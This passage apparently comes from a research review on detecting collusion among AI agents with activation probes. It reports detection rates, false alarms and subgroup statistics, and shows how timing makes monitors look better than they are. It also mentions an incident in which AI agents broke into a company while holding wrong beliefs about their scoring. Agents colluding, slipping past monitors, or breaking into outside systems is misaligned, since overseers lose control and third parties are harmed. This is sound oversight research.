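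The researchers then gave agents the same instruction but let each decide whether to follow it. A probe trained on these choices separated agents that colluded from agents that refused with a score of 0.98 in new scenarios. Without the instruction, it still scored 0.73 at telling colluders from refusers, so the activations contain some information about the decision. The best version of the probe detected only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its worst false alarms came from agents coordinating honestly in private.

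Timing can also make a monitor look better than it is. A rule that only checked whether anyone had chosen the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Rose and colleagues' perfect scores on the committee task are therefore weak evidence that a probe could give a warning in time.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested statistics that search subgroups of every size, using groups of three to eight agents. With the probe trained on refusers, the maximum caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the two searches caught 85% and 76%. The maximum probably did well because the instruction raised individual colluders' scores so much that a single score could set off the alarm. One of the searches also identified the colluders almost perfectly, but in most cases this meant identifying which agents had received the instruction.

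### Shared beliefs

Both studies test whether agents are trying to achieve something together, but neither measures whether the agents believe the same thing. Two robots can both believe that the cup is in the drawer without having any joint plan. They can also agree to hide the cup from its owner while one thinks it is in the drawer and the other thinks it is in the garage.

Auditing a shared belief also requires a different group statistic from the scaled sum. If the auditor has a probe for "the cup is in the drawer", the highest score helps show whether any robot believes it, and the lowest helps show whether all of them do. The scaled sum is the same for scores of (3, 3, 3, 0, 0) as for five scores of 1.8, even though two robots in the first group show no sign of the belief. Even if all five scores were high, the auditor would also need to measure what each robot believes about the others'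 beliefs to show common knowledge.

Written records can sometimes reveal a shared belief without any probes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It used incomplete records of the agents' messages and reasoning to reconstruct how they had cooperated and what they wrongly believed about how their work was scored.

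Researchers could adapt Mohsin and Rahman's controls to test probes for shared beliefs. Some robots would read "the cup is in the drawer" in a log they trust, and others would read the same sentence in a log they know to be wrong. A probe that detects only the sentence would give both groups high scores. A third group would see the cup in the drawer without reading about it. A useful probe should give high scores to the first and third groups and low scores to the second.
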